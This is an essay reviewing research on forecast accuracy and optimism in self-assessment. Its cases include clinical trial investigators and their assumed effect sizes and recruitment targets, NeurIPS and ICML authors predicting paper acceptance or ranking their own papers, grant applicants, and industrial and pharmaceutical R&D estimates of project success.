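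The oncologists were nearly right about the overall success rate but could not tell which trials would succeed. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, and their AUC was 0.52. Averaging their forecasts for each trial improved the Brier score to 0.25, but the averaged forecasts still did not separate positive trials from the rest. Each oncologist forecast only five trials, in one of three specialties, so the result depends on about 15 trials and a few surprises could have changed it.

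Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) found more forecasting skill in a larger test, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*. They recruited 148 experts on breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma, and randomly assigned about half to a short training exercise. In the exercise, the experts forecast five recently completed trials and then learned how accurate they had been. All the experts then forecast ongoing trials, making 1,217 forecasts of 25 trials in total.

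The training made no detectable difference. The mean Brier score was 0.21 with training and 0.22 without it, and the AUC was 0.73 with training and 0.70 without it. Both groups did better than a constant forecast of 50%, and their miscalibration was only 0.01, compared with 0.064 for the principal investigators' forecasts of their own results. Because these experts were already well calibrated, they had little to gain from learning that they were too confident. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether feedback would help investigators forecasting their own work, whose forecasts are much more inflated. Five examples may also be too few to teach much.

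These experts ranked other people's trials almost as well as principal investigators ranked their own, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.73 against 0.76. The comparison suggests that any advantage the investigators have in ranking is modest, but it cannot settle whether they have one, because the trials were different and the investigators' figure has a wide margin of error. The outside experts were clearly better calibrated.

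### Effect sizes assumed in trial designs

Most investigators never state a probability, but nearly all of them write down how large an effect their trial is designed to detect. That number determines how many patients they need. When a trial compares two equal groups, the usual formula for 80% power and a 5% significance threshold is

patients per group ≈ 15.7 / δ²,

where δ is the standardised effect size, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread among patients). Assuming an effect twice as large cuts the number of patients by three quarters. If the assumption is too high, the trial will probably be too small.

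Rothwell, Julious and Cooper (2018), in *A study of target effect sizes in randomised controlled trials*, examined 107 trials funded by a large British public funder, the Health Technology Assessment programme. The programme publishes a report on every trial whatever the result, so the sample is unusually fair. The median assumed effect was 0.30 and the median observed effect was 0.11. If the true effect is 0.30, a trial needs about 175 patients per group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If the true effect is 0.11, a trial of that size has only about an 18% chance, and would need about 1,300 patients per group to have an 80% chance.

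Trials in leading journals show the same pattern. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 263 trials that aimed to show that a heart or circulation treatment was superior. The median assumed relative risk was 0.72, which means 28% fewer heart attacks, deaths or other events with the new treatment. The median observed relative risk was 0.91, or 9% fewer events. The observed effect was smaller than assumed in 82% of trials. In 61% of trials, investigators also overestimated the event rate among untreated patients, which makes a trial too small even when the assumed relative benefit is right.

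Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, examined trial protocols that one Dutch ethics committee approved between 2015 and 2018. The assumed effect exceeded the observed one in 40 of 50 trials, whereas unbiased guesses would have been too high in about half. The median assumed effect was 0.60 and the median observed effect was 0.43. The committee asked for a justification of the assumed effect in only three trials, and its review brought the assumption meaningfully closer to the result in one, by correcting a calculation error. Overestimation was small in trials with industry sponsors and in those based on pilot data, but large where investigators had relied on expert opinion or a conventional effect size. The real overestimate may be larger, because 31 otherwise eligible trials were excluded for lack of available results,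 and negative results usually take longer to appear.

These figures don't necessarily show what investigators believed. Benjamin and colleagues note that an investigator may design a small trial because they know they could never recruit enough patients for a large one. *Are treatment effect assumptions in orthodontic studies overoptimistic?* describes how an investigator can start with the number of patients or the money available and work backwards to the effect that the sample size formula requires.

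Assuming a larger improvement can sharply reduce the number of patients a trial needs. The 1995 article *Sample size* quotes the protocol of a cancer trial that needed 460 patients to detect an improvement from 45% to 60%, but only 263 to detect one from 45% to 65%. An investigator with access to only 263 patients would have had to state the larger improvement to make the trial look adequate, whatever improvement they expected.

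Rothwell and colleagues add that the assumed effect should be called a target difference. It may be the smallest benefit that would change medical practice, in which case the investigator has not claimed that the treatment will achieve it. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median trial in the Cochrane database, a large collection of medical trials, had only 13% power to detect its treatment's true effect, and that 88% of trials had less than 80% power. The paper similarly notes that this need not mean the investigators planned badly, since many treatments do not provide a worthwhile benefit.

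The survey of principal investigators gives a rough idea of how far they believe the optimistic assumptions in their trial designs. Someone who fully believed the assumptions in a typical design would forecast a positive result with a probability of 80% or 90%. The surveyed investigators gave 59.6% on average, and 43.3% of the trials were positive, so they doubted their designs considerably, though not enough. If their trials had about 80% power, these doubts covered slightly more than half of the gap between 80% and the actual success rate. This is approximate because a fifth of the 104 trials did not assign patients at random and the paper does not give the trials' planned power.

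The feasibility argument also has a weakness. If investigators kept their trials small because they were realistic about recruitment, they should at least have reached their targets. The surveyed investigators gave themselves a 78.8% chance of doing so, but 42.7% did.

### Recruitment promises and delivery

Many teams estimate how long recruitment will take by dividing the number of patients they need by the number they expect to enrol each month. For *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, White and Hind (2015) interviewed ten investigators and study managers who had run studies in British general practice. One described clinics that expected to see five or six suitable patients a month but found only one or two, so the study would take three times as long. It was also hard to estimate how many patients the exclusion rules would remove, because nobody knew how far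 the excluded groups overlapped. Trial researchers use the name Lasagna's Law for the tendency to overestimate how many patients are available.

*Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 388 trials funded by the UK's National Institute for Health Research, which intends to publish all the research it funds. About 63% reached their final recruitment target, but this overstates how accurate the original plans were. Teams had changed the target in 118 trials, lowering it in 79, and 79 of the 245 trials that reached it had needed extra time. Only 43% of the trials reached their final target without an extension. In two earlier groups of publicly funded British trials, which partly overlap with this one, 31% of trials funded between 1994 and 2002 and 40% of trials funded between 2004 and 2016 met their original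 target.

Promises about recruitment, like assumed effects, are not always honest forecasts. Hospitals often compete to join a trial, and *Perspective on optimizing clinical trials in critical care* reports that investigators, hoping to be chosen, frequently overstate how many patients they can recruit. The article recommends that each site count its eligible patients for a month or two before the sponsor selects it. Funders see these promises, but investigators also overestimated recruitment in the survey, where their answers had no effect on funding, so the wish to win money or patients is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

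In *Exploring reasons for recruitment failure in clinical trials*, Briel, Elger and colleagues (2021) interviewed 49 people with experience of running or overseeing trials. The most common explanation for recruitment failure, given by 26 of them, was over-optimistic or unreliable estimates of recruitment. Sixteen of the interviewees had led a trial that stopped early because too few patients joined, so these 16 were explaining their own failures with hindsight.

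Two small studies tested forecasts of recruitment directly. In *Estimating Site Performance (ESP)*, Bruhn, Treweek and colleagues (2019) asked ten trial managers at the University of Aberdeen whether each hospital or clinic they had just visited would meet its recruitment target. Trial managers organise a trial from day to day, so they were forecasting their own projects, although the staff at each site did the recruiting. The managers said yes for 43 of the 56 sites, and their forecasts were right for 35 of the 56 (62%). Saying yes every time would have been right for 34 (61%). The managers identified seven of the 22 sites that fell short.

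In the other study, *Clinical research nurse predictions of trial failure, recruitment and retention*, Shiely, Murphy and Millar (2023) gave five outsiders, all experienced research nurses in Ireland, the protocols of 18 finished or abandoned trials without telling them the outcomes. The nurses correctly judged whether the trial had recruited successfully in 74% of 23 assessments. The trial had failed in all ten assessments where they expected failure, and in six of the 13 where they expected success.

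For yes-or-no forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the forecaster correctly identified. This gives about 0.57 for the trial managers and 0.81 for the outside nurses, so the nurses were much better at telling successes from failures. But they had an easier task, because Shiely and colleagues had chosen many trials that had stopped early or never enrolled anyone, and some of those protocols had obvious faults. The nurses were still too optimistic, expecting 57% of the trials to recruit successfully when 30% had. They were right 70% of the time about whether recruitment had finished on time, but always answering no would have been right 78% of the time.

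## Authors and applicants forecasting acceptance

Authors who forecast whether their paper will be accepted are predicting other people's decision, which usually comes within a few months. Reviewers' opinions are hard to predict, but authors can easily look up a conference or journal's acceptance rate. The main study of these forecasts included that rate in its question.

### A survey of NeurIPS authors

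The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is a leading machine learning conference. Computer science conferences review full papers and usually publish the final version, so a NeurIPS paper counts much like a journal article in other fields. In *How do authors’ perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors’ perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024) asked authors who submitted papers in 2021 to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance. They sent the question four days after the deadline and told authors that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median forecast was 70% and the average was 67.7%. The conference accepted 25.8% of submissions that year.

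The team received 9,907 forecasts covering 6,278 of the 9,034 papers, which is 26.7% of the forecasts possible if every author had answered for every one of their papers. Of these forecasts, 27% were for papers that got in, so the respondents' papers were not unusually good or bad. Authors who didn't answer may have been less confident, but their forecasts would have had to average about 11% for authors as a whole to have been right on average.

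Forecasts of up to 35% matched the acceptance rate quite well. Above 35%, acceptance rates did not rise with the forecast, so papers given a 90% chance did no better than papers given a 50% chance. Authors seem to have recognised some of their weak papers but could not pick out their strong ones. Fewer than 15% of forecasts were below 40%, so few were in the accurate range, and more than 5% were 100%.

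Rastogi and colleagues also compared groups of authors by their Brier scores, adjusting for where the authors worked and for their seniority or gender. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to be area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, scored 0.33. Those it had invited to review scored 0.36, which is not reliably different, and the remaining authors did worse. Men scored 0.40 and women 0.44, a small difference that is probably not due to chance. Always answering with the 21% given in the question would have scored about 0.20, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Every group did worse than both.

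The differences in score between groups may not reflect differences in judgement. If everyone forecasts 70%, a group whose papers are accepted ten percentage points more often will score 0.04 lower, which is as large as the gap between men and women.

In the Waterloo experiments, students who recalled their own record before forecasting still predicted they would finish earlier than they did. The NeurIPS survey gave authors the 21% base rate in the question, and their forecasts were still far too high. An individual author may have good reason to expect better than 21%, but most authors cannot be far above average. The survey had no comparison group that answered without seeing the base rate, so seeing it may have lowered the forecasts somewhat.

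Some authors may have exaggerated. Rastogi and colleagues promised that reviewers and co-authors would not see the answers, but they acknowledge that anyone who feared a leak had a reason to give a high number. They also describe an earlier survey at an Australian engineering education conference, in which 75% of the authors who answered rated their paper above its reviewers' average rating.

Reading the reviews did not generally lower authors' opinions of their papers. After the first reviews arrived, Rastogi and colleagues asked authors whether their opinion of their paper's scientific contribution had changed, and received 4,435 answers (a response rate of 12.3%). About half reported a change. Over 30% had become more positive, even among those whose papers NeurIPS later rejected, so at most about a fifth had become more negative. The question was about the paper's merit, so the answers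 do not show whether authors lowered their estimate of its chances of acceptance.

### How predictable acceptance is

No author could have forecast the decisions perfectly, because reviewers disagree. To measure how much they disagree, the 2021 organisers chose 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two committees, as described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, and neither knew that the other existed.

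The two committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. If each had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate (22.7%), they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, and of those that one rejected, the other accepted 14.9%.

These results limit how well anyone could forecast acceptance. If a paper has probability p of being accepted by a newly chosen committee, two such committees will disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). A forecaster who knows p and reports it has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is half the probability of disagreement. The best possible average score is therefore half the 23.0% disagreement rate, or 0.115.

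| Forecaster of NeurIPS 2021 decisions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Knows each paper's exact chance | 0.115 |
| Knows what another committee decided | 0.155 |
| Always states the base rate | 0.176 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 |
| Authors invited to be area chairs | 0.33 |
| Authors invited to review | 0.36 |

The first three scores come from the 882 papers in the experiment, and the last two come from the survey, which had a slightly higher acceptance rate. That difference changes the scores by only about 0.02. Knowing every paper's exact chance of acceptance would improve on the base rate's score by only about a third. The authors scored much worse than that, so inconsistent reviewing explains little of their error.

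The experiment also shows that at most about 23% of the papers could have had a 70% or higher chance of acceptance, although at least half of the authors' forecasts were that high. If a paper has at least a 70% chance with each committee, both will accept it at least 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), but both committees accepted only 99 of the 882 papers, or 11.2%.

The organisers' blog post, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, reports that some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores, and that for 50 papers the authors commented only on that copy. The two committees may therefore have disagreed slightly more than they would have in ordinary reviewing. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. When the organisers asked the chairs of papers on which the committees had split, in 48% of their answers the chairs said that the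 paper could have gone either way. Borderline papers are still as hard for authors to forecast as papers that divide the experts, because an author gets only one decision.

Results were similar in other years. In a smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014, two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) estimated disagreement at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, by simulating pairs of committees from public review scores. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. Huang's method somewhat overstated agreement when tested against the 2021 experiment, so the true figures may be higher.

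### Asking authors to rank their papers

Acceptance probabilities estimated by different authors are hard to compare because some authors are more optimistic than others. Having each author rank their own papers avoids this problem. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors with several NeurIPS submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66 within an author's own papers.

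When two people had co-written the same two papers, they disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, almost as often as authors disagreed with the conference's decisions (34%). In 7.4% of pairs of papers, authors expected that the one they considered better was less likely to be accepted.

In 2021 Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania proposed the Isotonic Mechanism, which uses authors' rankings of their own papers to correct noisy review scores. The method finds the scores closest to the reviewers' scores, by total squared difference, that are consistent with the author's ranking. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks the third paper above the second but otherwise agrees with the reviewers' order. The method replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, 5.5, and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

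Authors can inflate a percentage but not a ranking, since only one paper can come first unless they declare a tie. They could still rank their papers dishonestly, but under certain assumptions they gain nothing by it. Suppose reviewers will give one of an author's two papers a 7 and the other a 5, and the better paper has a 70% chance of getting the 7. An honest ranking leaves the scores at 7 and 5 in 70% of cases and changes both to 6 in the other 30%. A reversed ranking changes both to 6 in 70% of cases.

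The total is 12 either way, so the author cannot gain points by lying. A false ranking only makes equal scores more likely. Su's proof assumes that authors know the true order of their papers and that an extra point is worth more to them on a higher-scoring paper, for instance because top papers win prizes. Such an author prefers 7 and 5 to 6 and 6, and so does best by ranking the papers honestly.

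The result can change if authors have a different goal. Suppose the conference accepts every paper with a score of at least 6 and the author wants as many acceptances as possible. Scores of 7 and 5 give one acceptance, while 6 and 6 give two. In the example, an honest ranking leads to 1.3 acceptances on average and a reversed ranking to 1.7. Several commentators raised this objection. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept it in *Rejoinder* but note that conferences seldom apply such a strict threshold. They add that senior researchers might favour papers by students who need a publication.

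### Trials at ICML from 2023 to 2026

The first large test was at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,342 authors' rankings of their own submissions, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 submissions. They told authors that the rankings would not affect decisions. The conference accepted 37.8% of the papers that authors ranked highest and 26.1% of those they ranked lowest.

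To test the adjustment, the team picked one review score at random for each paper, adjusted it using the rankings, and compared it with the average of the paper's other scores. Adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how the team combined rankings from co-authors. The gain in practice would probably be smaller, because conferences already reduce noise by averaging three or four scores. The test also assumes the other reviewers' scores are correct, so it cannot show whether the adjusted scores are closer to a paper's real merit.

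Su and colleagues also asked authors how likely it was that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as high as their highest-ranked one. The average answer was 36.6%, and the outcome occurred for 42.2% of authors. This 5.6-point error is much smaller than the 42-point gap between the average forecast and the acceptance rate at NeurIPS. One likely reason is that optimism about one's own work raises the forecast for every paper, so it largely cancels out in a comparison.

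Authors' rankings of their own papers also predict later citations to some extent. In *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2026) counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 of the ranked papers. Authors' top-ranked papers received an average of 20 citations, twice as many as their lowest-ranked papers, and the ratio was about the same among accepted and rejected papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author.

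The averages depend heavily on a few highly cited papers, as the median paper had four citations and the most cited had 979. Of the papers the team predicted would be in the most-cited quarter, 31.8% of those picked using self-rankings were, compared with 30.7% of those picked using reviewers' final scores. Authors may also promote their favourite papers more, which would raise citations even if their judgement were poor. The gap remained after the team excluded authors' citations of their own work, but other kinds of promotion are harder to rule out.

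In these trials the rankings had no consequences, and only 59.4% of the authors surveyed in 2023 said they would probably give the same ranking if it counted. After further trials in 2024 and 2025, ICML began using rankings in its 2026 review process, but only to flag papers for closer attention. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the organisers compare each paper's original score with its adjusted score. If the two differ widely, the area chair sees a warning and can reread the reviews or recruit another reviewer. The warning does not show whether the authors think the paper is better or worse than the reviewers do, so the chair cannot simply side with the authors.

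The organisers flagged about 1,000 papers as having high or very high disagreement, about 4% of the 24,661 submissions reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Su and colleagues expect flagging papers this way to give authors less incentive to lie than using adjusted scores to accept papers would. They also warn that authors may learn to game the system over several years. In May 2026 they were still running a randomised experiment at ICML on how the length of an author's ranking affects the results, so there was no evidence yet that rankings stay as accurate once they matter.

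Rankings help most with authors who submit many papers, which could disadvantage junior researchers. Only 24.3% of authors at ICML 2023 submitted more than one paper, although 77.0% of papers had at least one such author. Su and colleagues suggest dividing long lists into shorter ones by topic, which spreads the benefit more evenly. Doing so still reduced the squared error by about 21% in the 2023 data.

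### Applicants' chances of winning a grant

Ranking is less practical for grants, because applicants seldom have several proposals under review at once. The 195 American astronomers and psychologists surveyed in *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) had submitted about one proposal a year to the main federal agencies. A funder would usually have to ask an applicant for a probability instead of a ranking.

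There is little evidence on how accurately grant applicants would estimate their chance of funding. No one seems to have asked many applicants for this probability and compared their answers with the decisions, as the NeurIPS survey did for papers. NeurIPS authors are the closest substitute, but they knew their answers would not affect the decision, whereas an applicant giving an estimate to a funder has money at stake. Grant reviewers also disagree a great deal. Von Hippel and von Hippel cite a large study in which agreement between reviewers was only 0.15 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so even a well-informed applicant probably could not forecast the decision accurately.

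Von Hippel and von Hippel's 2015 survey of grant applicants did not ask for forecasts, but its figures show how much time applicants could lose by overestimating their chances. The average proposal took its lead investigator 116 hours and the other investigators 55 hours between them. Proposals that took longer to write were no more likely to win. If each application has an independent chance p of success, the chance of winning nothing in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected work per grant won is 171/p hours.

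Federal agencies were funding roughly 20% of proposals. At that rate, a team that applies once a year has a 51% chance of having no grant after three years, and spends an average of 855 hours on applications for each grant it wins. If its members overestimated their chances by the same ratio as the NeurIPS authors, they would put their chance of funding at slightly over 50%, expect to spend about 330 hours per grant, and estimate only about an 11% chance of having no grant after three years. A laboratory that hired staff based on those estimates would often be unable to keep them.

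Applying may still be worthwhile at a 20% success rate. The average request was about $596,000, so the expected research funding is about $119,000 for 171 hours of work. But preparing a proposal can take much longer. *Can’t We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) surveyed applicants for energy research grants in Austria and found that a new proposal took about 50 working days. At the success rate of the time, applicants together spent about 300 person-days per funded proposal.

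An applicant who forecasts from a base rate also has to choose which one to use. Von Hippel and von Hippel found 50 researchers who had applied in both 2009–11 and 2012 and knew the 2012 decision. Of the 35 who had won a grant in the earlier period, 17 won again, compared with one of the 15 who had not. Because the second group was so small, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 32%. But if the rate is close to the observed 7%, a researcher without recent funding who forecasts the agency's overall rate of 20% is overestimating their chances about threefold.

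## Industrial research teams and their estimates of technical success

Since the 1960s, companies choosing between research projects have asked for each project's probability of technical success (PTS), the chance that it will solve its technical problems and produce what it promised. The probability of commercial success is the chance that the resulting product will then sell. IRI's *TVP*, a set of metrics for industrial research, multiplies the two to get a project's overall chance of success, so a project with an 80% chance of technical success and a 50% chance of commercial success has a 40% chance overall.

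Many companies put these numbers into a formula for ranking projects:

expected profit ratio = PTS × probability of commercial success × net profit / development cost.

Inflating every PTS by the same proportion would not change the order of the projects, so a company that ranks them this way depends mostly on discrimination.

The forecaster may be the project's leader, a colleague in the same laboratory or a senior manager. Company records often don't show which, so it can be unclear whether they contain self-forecasts.

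### Company records from the 1960s

Meadows and Marquis (1968), in *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects*, compared forecasts with results for 144 completed projects in five commercial laboratories. Three of the laboratories belonged to chemical companies, one to an instrument company and one to an equipment manufacturer. The forecasts came from forms that staff filled in when the company first approved each project. The actual costs came from accounting records, and project leaders reported whether their projects had succeeded.

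Only two of the laboratories had recorded probabilities of success. In both, staff estimated them before deciding whether to fund a project, so the forecasters worked for the company but were not necessarily the people who would do the research. For one of the chemical laboratories, Meadows and Marquis grouped the projects by stated probability and compared each group's success rate with its forecast. They concluded that neither the technical nor the commercial probabilities usefully distinguished the more successful projects from the less successful ones.

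The commercial forecasts covered only 20 projects, because projects had to succeed technically to have anything to sell. If ten of the 20 had succeeded, the standard error of the AUC would have been about 0.13. The test would then have had only about an even chance of distinguishing guesswork from forecasts that ranked projects as well as the trial investigators surveyed by Benjamin and colleagues ranked their own results. At the equipment manufacturer, Mansfield and Brandenburg found in 1966 that projects given higher probabilities succeeded more often, but the relationship was too weak for accurate predictions.

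The cost forecasts were also poor. Even in the laboratory with the most accurate forecasts, they explained only 25% of the variance in actual costs after the best linear correction. In a second laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their estimates and a quarter cost more than 2.4 times the estimate. Meadows and Marquis suggest that managers use such records to judge new estimates. A manager in the second laboratory who received an estimate of $10,000 could assume a 25% chance that the project would cost more than $24,000.

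They also found that companies typically spent over half of their development budgets on projects that failed technically or commercially, and argued that eliminating forecasting errors would save that money. Accurate forecasts could not save all of it, though, because a company that knew ten projects each had a 60% chance of success might sensibly fund all ten and expect four to fail.

### Right on average, poor at ranking

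The economist Edwin Mansfield described a larger set of forecasts in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations* (1996). They came from a company that made proprietary medicines, which are sold directly to the public. For each of 79 finished projects, the company had recorded a probability of technical completion when the project was formally proposed. The average forecast was 81%, and 76% of the projects met their technical objectives. Very few other sets of forecasts made at the start of research projects have an average this close to the actual success rate.

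The same forecasts were little use for identifying which projects would succeed. Even when Mansfield used them in the way that minimised mistakes, they were wrong for about 30% of projects. Mansfield compares this with the 36% expected by chance, which is the error rate from predicting success for a random 76% of the projects and failure for the rest. But predicting success for every project would have been wrong only 24% of the time.

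Although the forecasts were accurate on average, they were too low for projects that attempted small technical advances and too high for those that attempted medium or large ones. Someone using them to choose between an easy project and an ambitious one would have underestimated the difference in risk.

The company was much worse at forecasting time and money. On average, its projects cost 2.11 times as much as estimated and took 2.95 times as long. One possible explanation is that teams could keep working until they met their objectives, which would make technical success easier to forecast than the finishing date. At a prescription drug company, the ratios were 1.78 for cost and 1.61 for time, and over 80% of projects exceeded their estimates.

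*Calling the shots in R&D* (Balthasar, 1978), based on the Swiss drug company Sandoz, is more optimistic and argues that subjective probabilities can reliably estimate potential success five to ten years ahead. This need not conflict with Mansfield's results, because forecasts can get the number of successes right without identifying which projects will succeed, and a company planning its future product range mainly needs to know the number.

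Most of this evidence dates from the 1960s and 1970s. In 1996 Mansfield interviewed a few research executives, who thought little had changed. Many believed forecasts had become worse because staff cuts had left laboratories less able to make them.

### Who gives the probability

Two people in the same company can give different probabilities of success for the same project. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects* (Rubenstein and Schröder, 1977) examined why. It divided estimation into four phases, in which a manager takes in information about the project, evaluates it, turns the evaluation into a probability and reviews the result. It found that a manager's relation to the project and rank in the organisation may help explain the differences. If one project leader gives a project 70% and another manager gives a different project 60%, the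 gap may therefore come from the managers as much as from the projects.

Meadows and Marquis report that in one chemical laboratory, projects suggested by the laboratory's own staff cost 2.20 times their estimates on average, compared with 2.02 for ideas from the marketing department and 1.27 for ideas from customers. Customers' ideas were also much more likely to lead to sales. Meadows and Marquis think the difference probably comes from the difficulty of the projects rather than from researchers overrating their own ideas, because customers tend to ask for changes to existing products while laboratory staff propose harder problems. An earlier study of 26 military programmes supports this explanation, since costs were 1.4 times the estimate for small technical advances and 3.4 times for large ones.

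How a laboratory makes decisions may also affect the accuracy of its forecasts. At the third chemical company, a committee of senior managers had controlled the work until a reorganisation gave most decisions to teams of technical, production and marketing staff. The same people's cost forecasts were significantly more accurate in the two years after the change than in the two years before. The study did not include an unchanged laboratory for comparison, so something else may have caused the improvement.

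### Why a falling series of forecasts is informative

William Souder got a more encouraging result in a 1969 study at the chemical company Monsanto by following forecasts over time. The pattern of a project's repeated forecasts predicted whether it would succeed or fail.

The simplest explanation is that teams learn more about a project as they work on it. Suppose 100 projects all start with a 50% chance of success. After a year, half run into technical trouble and their leaders lower the forecast to 20%, while the other leaders raise theirs to 80%. If these forecasts are calibrated, 10 of the troubled projects and 40 of the others will succeed. The initial forecasts have an AUC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.25. A year later, the AUC is 0.80 and the Brier score is 0.16, although the average forecast is still 50%.

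Thinking about a project for longer before it starts does not seem to make estimates more accurate. *The Use of Subjective Probability Estimates in Assessing Project Completion Times*, a short 1969 paper on maintenance work, reports little evidence that estimates of completion times improve before work begins. An earlier study of construction had found the same. Research is less routine than maintenance, so its early estimates should be even harder to improve by planning alone.

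The example explains why a later forecast is better than an early one, but not why the direction of change should matter. If leaders took full account of new information, a project whose estimate had fallen from 80% to 60% would have the same chance of success as one whose estimate had always been 60%. The fall adds information only if people revise too little. A leader whose project's true chance has dropped from 80% to 40% may lower the estimate only to 60%, so the fall is a sign that the true chance is lower still.

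A change in one person's forecasts is also easier to interpret than a single forecast, because comparing forecasts by the same person cancels much of that person's usual optimism, as it does when authors rank their own papers. If a habitual optimist goes from 95% to 75%, the project's chances have probably fallen, even though 75% is higher than a cautious colleague's steady 65%.

IRI expects a project's probability of success to stay constant or rise as development proceeds, which is reasonable for projects that survive. Across all projects, however, calibrated forecasts must fall about as much as they rise, as in the example. If a company's estimates rarely fall, it is probably not hearing about problems in its projects.

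Mansfield's best data on repeated forecasts concern profits. One of the largest American companies forecast the profits from each new product and process after developing it, then revised the forecast every year. Mansfield and a colleague followed 57 of these innovations. One year after development, the forecast was wrong by a factor of two or more for 62% of the products and 50% of the processes. After five years, the figures were 15% and 6%.

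Some of this improvement was inevitable, because Mansfield took the company's own forecast nine years after development as the true figure. The revisions also followed sales rather than laboratory results. Although the company learned how each product was doing, its initial forecasts for new products did not become more accurate over the years covered by the study.

Forecasts made during a project can also affect its outcome. Meadows and Marquis describe a loop in which managers allocate staff according to a forecast, see the results late and imperfectly, and then revise both the forecast and the staffing. When one project falls behind, any engineers added to it have to come from another, which may then fail for lack of people. Projects that ended for non-technical reasons, such as staff shortages or a change in the company's market, took up 27% of the equipment manufacturer's development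 budget. A falling forecast may predict failure partly because managers give up on the project. Engineers also have a reason to delay reporting bad news, because they know the penalties for falling behind schedule.

### Outside experts and inventors' ideas

Independent inventors can pay outsiders to forecast whether their ideas will succeed. From 1976 the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo reviewed inventors' ideas for a fee, about US$185 in 1995. An analyst spent five to seven hours rating each idea on 37 criteria, such as likely profitability and development risk, and gave it an overall grade from A to E. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, surveyed the inventors by telephone to find out which ideas had ever led to a sale.

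| Grade and advice | Ideas reviewed 1989–93 | Share that reached the market | Ideas reviewed 1994–2001 | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: promising, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go ahead, expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

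The analysts ranked the first set of ideas well, with an AUC of 0.81. Some inventors may have given up because of a low grade, which would make the grades look more accurate than they were, but Åstebro and Chen found that this effect was small. For the later period, the counts in the table give an AUC of only about 0.60, as the analysts gave over 80% of ideas a D and so hardly distinguished between them. Åstebro and Koehler nevertheless consider that the analysts remained accurate in those years.

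The experts never stated probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler inferred them, and also concluded that they were far too high. They built a statistical model that used the ratings to predict whether an expert would give a grade of A, B or C, and treated its output as the expert's probability that the idea would reach the market. The experts gave one of those grades to 148 of the 559 ideas, so the inferred probabilities averaged about 26%, more than twice the actual success rate. Much of the apparent optimism therefore comes from treating a C, which meant only modest expected returns, as a forecast of success. Before anyone had collected the results, the senior analyst said the centre expected less than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, which was about right.

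Their explanation is still plausible. The analysts had a large library of past reviews, but they searched it for a few similar ideas instead of working out how often ideas succeeded overall. An expert can rank ideas well this way while having only a vague sense of each one's chances.

The study did not test inventors' own forecasts, but most inventors presumably thought their ideas had a reasonable chance, since they had spent an average of about 6,600 Canadian dollars on development before the review. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those graded A or B, −13% for C and −29% for D.

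### Drug companies' estimates today

Drug companies now rely heavily on such probabilities, usually for technical and regulatory success together, since a drug also needs official approval. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reviews how companies set these probabilities. The simplest method uses a base rate from the industry or from the company's own past projects. Eight papers published between 2010 and 2018 reported overall success rates between 8.3% and 13.4%. A base rate is objective but ignores the particular drug, so companies often adjust it by judgement. Some also involve people from outside the project. Eli Lilly has had an independent review board since 1997, and Novartis collects estimates from experts.

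No drug company seems to have published a comparison of these estimates with results since 2020, so it is unclear whether independent review has made them more accurate. A rough calculation in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive suggests that companies overestimate the expected value of drugs entering phase III trials by 25% to 45%, because they select the drugs with the highest estimates. The calculation does not compare companies' estimates with actual results.

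A single company would also struggle to check its estimates of overall success. If it started trials of 20 drugs, each with a 10% chance of approval, it would expect two approvals but would have a 12% chance of getting none. Forecasts for individual trial phases would be easier to test, because more drugs succeed at each phase and the results arrive sooner.

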